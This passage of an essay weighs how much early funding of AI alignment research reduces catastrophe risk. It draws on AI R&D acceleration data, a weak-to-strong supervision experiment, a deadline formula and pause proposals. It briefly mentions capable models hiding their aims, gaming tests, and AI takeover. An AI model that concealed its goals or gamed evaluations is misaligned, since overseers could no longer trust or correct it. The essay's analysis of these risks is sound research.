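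Neither Ord's essay nor the 20% rate accounts for AI systems that do much of the research themselves. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic released the figures in September and plans to keep publishing such measurements. They cover how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

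Google DeepMind also credits AI with speeding up its work. In an interview published in November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

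The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

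METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that is right, a funder who starts training undergraduates now will get almost no research from them before then. Even if progress only stays twice as fast, capabilities that would have taken ten years will arrive in five, about the length of a PhD.

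AI agents have already carried out one alignment project almost by themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude agents that proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

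### Cheap labour and scarce judgement

Results like this could make early human research almost worthless. The hypothetical institute cost $30 million and added 50 researcher-years to the field. The same money would now cover the computing costs of about 1,700 projects like the April experiment. If AI systems eventually do as much alignment research as 100,000 people, they will produce 50 researcher-years of work in about four hours. A funder who expects this to happen soon might do better to save the money and buy automated research later.

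But the agents succeeded on a problem that already had a score, and much of alignment lacks one. There is no agreed test for whether a very capable model is hiding its aims, and without one, a million agents could produce plausible reports that nobody can rank. Early researchers can turn vague worries into precise problems, build tests that a model can't easily game, and train people to tell a real solution from one that only looks convincing. The weak transfer to larger models shows why people still need to check results that score well.

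The speed-up depends heavily on which view is right. If AI multiplies the field's useful input tenfold every year, a lasting 10% increase in that input brings results forward by at most 15 days, by the earlier formula. If progress is instead limited by the number of qualified judges, which grows by 21% a year, a lasting 10% increase in judges could bring results forward by up to six months. Anthropic expects human review to become a similar bottleneck in its own programming if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

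AI may learn to judge research too. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would have done next. The best model made a better choice than the person 51% of the time in November 2025, and 64% in April 2026. The comparison is biased toward the models, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude judged which choice was better. Still, the improvement took only five months. The April experiment is also relevant because if weak models can reliably supervise strong ones, the field will need fewer expert human judges.

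Tests go out of date as well. Anthropic reports that in 15 months, models went from reproducing about 20% of the results in one benchmark of published research to reproducing nearly all of them. A test built today may be useless by the time automated researchers need it, but people who know how to build tests can make new ones. So the argument from scarce judgement, like Ord's argument, favours investing in people over funding particular results early. But it favours people who can become good judges within a year or two, such as experienced researchers from nearby fields, more than students who are eight years from a PhD.

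Cheap research labour also helps alignment only if somebody uses it for that purpose. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to KSL. For research that AI did itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it classified work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data may not reveal whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether human oversight can keep pace. If capabilities gain more, alignment could have far more labour than today and still fall further behind. Early investment might then matter most through the people it placed inside AI companies, who can argue for safety to get a larger share of the computing power.

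## From years gained to reduced risk

The value of a speed-up depends on what the result is for. Getting a better crop a year sooner adds a year of better harvests, but a method for controlling AI systems may be worth nothing if it arrives after the systems it was meant to control.

### An extra year of better crops

*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimated what a delay to the Green Revolution would have cost. High-yielding crops spread through the developing world from the mid-1960s, and most of the early varieties came from two research institutes. The International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines in 1960. The International Center for Maize and Wheat Improvement opened in Mexico in 1967 and grew out of a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation had funded there since the 1940s. Foundations and government aid agencies paid for both institutes,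 and other countries could use their varieties freely.

To make this estimate, Gollin and colleagues first compared crops within each country. Before a crop's first high-yielding variety came out, its yields followed the same trend as those of other crops, but 40 years afterwards they were 75% higher relative to the others. The researchers then compared countries. New varieties of wheat, rice and maize came out in about 1965, and those of most other crops came much later. Countries where farmers already grew a lot of wheat or rice therefore got an earlier and often larger boost, for reasons that had little to do with how well their economies were doing. These differences provide a natural experiment on how better crops affect income.

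If the same gains had come ten years later, GDP per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010. Lost income between 1965 and 2010 would have totaled $83 trillion, about a year of world output.

The $83 trillion is the value of having the technology ten years sooner, and the value of the institutes depends on how many years they actually saved. Gollin and colleagues accept that commercial breeders or national programmes might eventually have made the same breakthroughs. They write that "we cannot know how much longer it would have taken", and assume at least a decade. They also estimate the cost of a 25-year delay, and of having no Green Revolution at all, which would have left GDP per person 51% lower. If the institutes saved only one year, they deserve credit for roughly a tenth of the $83 trillion.

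The evidence on the length of the delay is mixed. Researchers in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the institutes started with good plants, and somebody else could have started with them too. But India's national rice programme was making only a few dozen crosses between varieties a year in about 1960, while the rice institute averaged more than 2,500 in its early years, so India at least was not close behind. (Gollin served on a panel that assesses the institutes' impact while writing early drafts of the study.)

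A speed-up of even one year would have been worth many times what the institutes cost. Cotton-Barratt's formula for research of unknown difficulty also values a speed-up by multiplying the time gained by a constant benefit per year.

### The chance of just missing a deadline

Suppose an investment brings an alignment result forward by s years, from date t to t − s. The investment determines whether the result arrives in time only if the deadline falls between those two dates. If the deadline is later, the result would have been in time anyway, and if it is earlier, the result is too late even with the investment.

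When s is small, the probability of that is s × h, where h is the probability per year that the deadline falls just before the result would have arrived. If the arrival date is also uncertain, h is an average over the possible dates.

A result that arrives in time still needs somebody to use it, which happens with probability u. Using it then lowers the probability of a catastrophe from r₀ to r₁. Multiplying everything together gives

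reduction in risk = s × h × u × (r₀ − r₁).

In the earlier model of a field growing 25% a year, a lasting 10% lift in research brought a result forward by 0.38 years. Suppose that h is 5 percentage points per year, that AI companies have a 50% chance of using the result, and that using it cuts the risk from 20% to 5%. The investment then reduces the risk by

0.38 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.0014,

or about 0.14 percentage points. That is a one-in-700 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Only the 0.38 comes from a model, and the other three inputs are illustrative.

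### How the answer changes

| Inputs | Reduction in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The example | 0.14 |
| Speed-up of four days, as from a single year's extra research | 0.004 |
| Deadline density of 12.5 points a year | 0.36 |
| 10% chance of use | 0.03 |
| Risk falls from 20% to 19% | 0.01 |
| Speed-up, density, chance of use and risk removed all halved | 0.009 |
| All four doubled | 2.3 |

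Errors compound because the inputs are multiplied together. If a funder is unsure of each input by a factor of two in either direction, the estimate ranges from 0.009 to 2.3 points, a 256-fold spread.

Forecasts of advanced AI give a rough idea of the density. Ord gives a one-in-five chance within five years, which averages 4 percentage points a year. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 puts about half the probability in the next four years, or around 12.5 points a year. These forecasts can change quickly. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported in 2026 that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

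The density also depends on when the result is due. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 2028 and 2048, which gives 5 points a year. A result due in 2027 is already in time, and one due in 2050 is too late even if it comes 0.38 years sooner. The investment gains nothing in either case because h is zero. A realistic forecast has no sharp edges, so the gain fades gradually. Someone who expects the deadline in about 2030 and a general solution to alignment in 2060 should see almost no value in getting that solution a few months sooner, and should look for more modest results that could be ready in about 2030.

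A very early result can still be valuable if other research builds on it, as happened with RLHF. In that case, the relevant input to the formula is how much sooner the later results arrive.

Alignment probably won't depend on a single result either. If ten results each removed 1.5 points of risk, bringing all ten forward by 0.38 years would reduce risk by the same 0.14 points, with the other inputs unchanged.

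If AI doubled the speed of both safety and capability research, the lead would shrink to 0.19 years. But the probability of the deadline would be spread over half as many years, so h would rise to 10 points a year and the gain would stay the same. If AI sped up only capability research, the deadline would come sooner, but safety results would arrive no earlier.

### Work that moves the deadline

If the same investment also brings the deadline forward by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, the result gains only 0.18 years on the deadline, and the reduction in risk falls by about half, from 0.14 to 0.07 points. Ten weeks is within the range of 8 to 16 weeks by which Habryka thought the release of ChatGPT had hastened advanced AI.

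The true loss could be larger, because an earlier deadline leaves less time for all safety research. Suppose two equally important results share the 15 points of risk reduction, and the investment speeds up only one of them. The speed-up lowers risk by 0.071 points, but the earlier deadline raises it by 0.075 points by leaving less time for both results. The investment does slightly more harm than good, even though it speeds up the one result by almost twice as much as it speeds up AI.

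Safety research can also bring the deadline forward by making developers more willing to release their systems. Selfish developers may accept more risk than is good for humanity, and *a simple model of agi deployment risk* suggests that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce total risk.

A policy that delays AI enters the formula with the opposite sign. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but proposes legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has promised delayed it by 37. The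 delays are modest because companies continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

A delay of 126 days (0.35 years) reduces the risk by 0.13 points with the other inputs unchanged, nearly as much as the lasting 10% lift in research. Together the two give a lead of 0.73 years and a reduction of 0.27 points. The policy also has an advantage over an institute, since it gives every safety result the same extra time. But that time helps only if researchers use it, and the deadline will hardly move if developers in other countries don't wait.

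Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is too short. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a disagreement about h in the formula. A short delay could easily decide whether researchers finish in time if they are a year or two from the results they need, but probably not if they are a decade away.

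### Does faster technology raise the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely. Their main model covers dangers, such as nuclear war, that persist as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if some later level is much safer, and faster progress shortens the time spent at dangerous levels before reaching it. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, which makes a safe level more likely to exist.

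Other dangers come from taking a step, such as switching on a new kind of AI system for the first time. If each step carries a fixed risk, taking the same steps sooner does not change the total risk.

Alignment is a different case if safety research can't keep up with AI. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures keep improving on their old schedule, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. The deadline formula similarly assumes that less of the safety work will be finished if AI comes sooner. Funding alignment research instead speeds up safety work while AI stays on its schedule. So their general case for faster progress doesn't show that hastening AI is harmless, and it doesn't count against funding alignment.

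Delaying AI leaves the world exposed to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimates that nuclear war and climate change each have about a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. At that rate, a 0.35-year delay adds less than 0.001 percentage points of risk from the two combined. New technologies such as synthetic biology may be much more dangerous, and an aligned superintelligence might protect people from them, so a delay of decades would be harder to justify than one of months.

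### Safety that builds up gradually

The deadline formula gives a result no value if it arrives late. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), instead assumes that safety knowledge accumulates and that each addition makes AI somewhat less dangerous from then on. The paper models a takeoff, the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them only as an example. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate removes 64% of the danger at every later stage.

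Early investment looks far more valuable in this model. If researchers entered the takeoff with an extra 0.38 years of safety knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 61%, about a hundred times the reduction in the deadline example. If the risk started at 25%, it would fall to 18%.

These numbers are large because of the assumptions that the takeoff is certain to happen, that companies apply everything researchers learn, and that safety research is very productive. A lead built up before the takeoff is also probably worth less than the same number of months during it, when researchers have better models to work with.

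The productivity of safety research matters most, and it is little more than a guess. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan chose a value that reproduces the AI Futures Project's example, in which strict risk limits cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The benefit of a delay also depends on this number. With Gan's value, making the takeoff one month longer lowers the risk from 75% to about 73%. If safety research achieved nothing, the extra month would only expose people to danger for longer.

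Other guesses fall between the two models. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* supposes that the risk would be 50% if superintelligence arrived immediately, and that alignment research lowers it by one percentage point a year. A lead of 0.38 years would then lower the risk by 0.38 points. Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover if strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety, and 75% if there is almost no effort. Spread evenly over the ten years, the difference is nearly seven points a year, or 2.6 points for the same lead. This overstates the value of time, because the two scenarios also differ in how much governments and companies care about safety.

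AI companies could also reduce the risk by doing more safety research later. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that moves some of its computing power from serving customers to safety research during the takeoff. If customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period, a 75% risk falls to 51%, and a 25% risk falls to 14%. Most of the extra research should come early in the takeoff, when more of the danger is still ahead. A funder who thinks companies will do this should expect a smaller benefit from investing now, because there will be less risk left to remove.

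### If AI waits for safety

A speed-up has a different kind of value if developers hold AI back until it is safe enough. Finishing the safety work 0.38 years sooner would then bring the benefits of AI forward by 0.38 years, much as with the improved crops.

Those benefits could be enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. About 24 million people die in 0.38 years, though new treatments would take time to reach everyone. Counting only the interests of people already alive, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is a few years at most. The best delay is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes acceptable, and also if it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

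Competing developers are unlikely to wait voluntarily. In Gan's model, three racing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Unless governments impose such a rule, the deadline formula probably describes the situation better.

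### What a smaller risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values risk reduction using the roughly $10 million that American policymakers assign to saving a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

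*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure, concluding that a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk of AI catastrophe. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without appealing to the distant future, to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

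At Jones's price, a reduction of 0.14 percentage points is worth about $14,000 to each American, or nearly $5 trillion for the whole country. The invented field gained its 0.38 years from about $340 million of extra research, so the benefit is roughly 14,000 times the cost. The research would still be worth funding if it reduced the risk by a thousandth as much.

A ratio that large is little help in choosing between alignment grants, because almost any grant would pass the test. It also rests on the assumption that the money reduces the risk at all. According to Jones, how much spending is justified depends on how effective it is, which nobody has measured.

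### Thorstad's objection

People who care about the distant future often value risk reduction even more highly, because a catastrophe would prevent all the centuries that might have followed. The philosopher David Thorstad replies that this argument works badly if the risk is high and stays high. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts with a simple model where every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future after this century is then

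v × (1 − r) / r.

The value of preventing a catastrophe now depends on how much risk remains afterward, because the people saved may die in the next one. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

In this model, cutting the current century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the level of risk. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth no more than one century. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high, because the gain is divided by the risk, r. A higher estimate of the risk therefore either makes no difference to the case for reducing it or weakens that case, although people often give high risk as a reason to work on it.

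The case is much stronger if humanity is living through what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a low level. Thorstad's model for that situation can be applied to the 0.14-point reduction, assuming a 20% risk in this century:

| Risk per century | Value of a 0.14-point reduction, in years like the present |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 0.7 |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 3 |
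| 20% for five centuries, then 0.1% | 59 |
| 20% for this century only, then 0.1% | 142 |

The reduction is worth about 200 times as much in the last row as in the first. Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the values, but Thorstad finds that pessimism then lowers them by an even larger factor.

Thorstad thinks a short time of perils followed by great safety is unlikely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect one, which is that societies buy more safety as they grow richer. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of their model, and they believe the current version withstands the criticism. Some people also expect an aligned superintelligence to prevent most later catastrophes. If they are right, solving alignment would help end the time of perils, and reducing the risk from AI would be worth much more than reducing an equal risk from another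 source.

Even the lowest value in the table, seven-tenths of a year of life for the whole world, would be an excellent bargain at $340 million. Thorstad's objection mainly affects claims that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. It doesn't affect Jones's calculation, which counts only people alive now.
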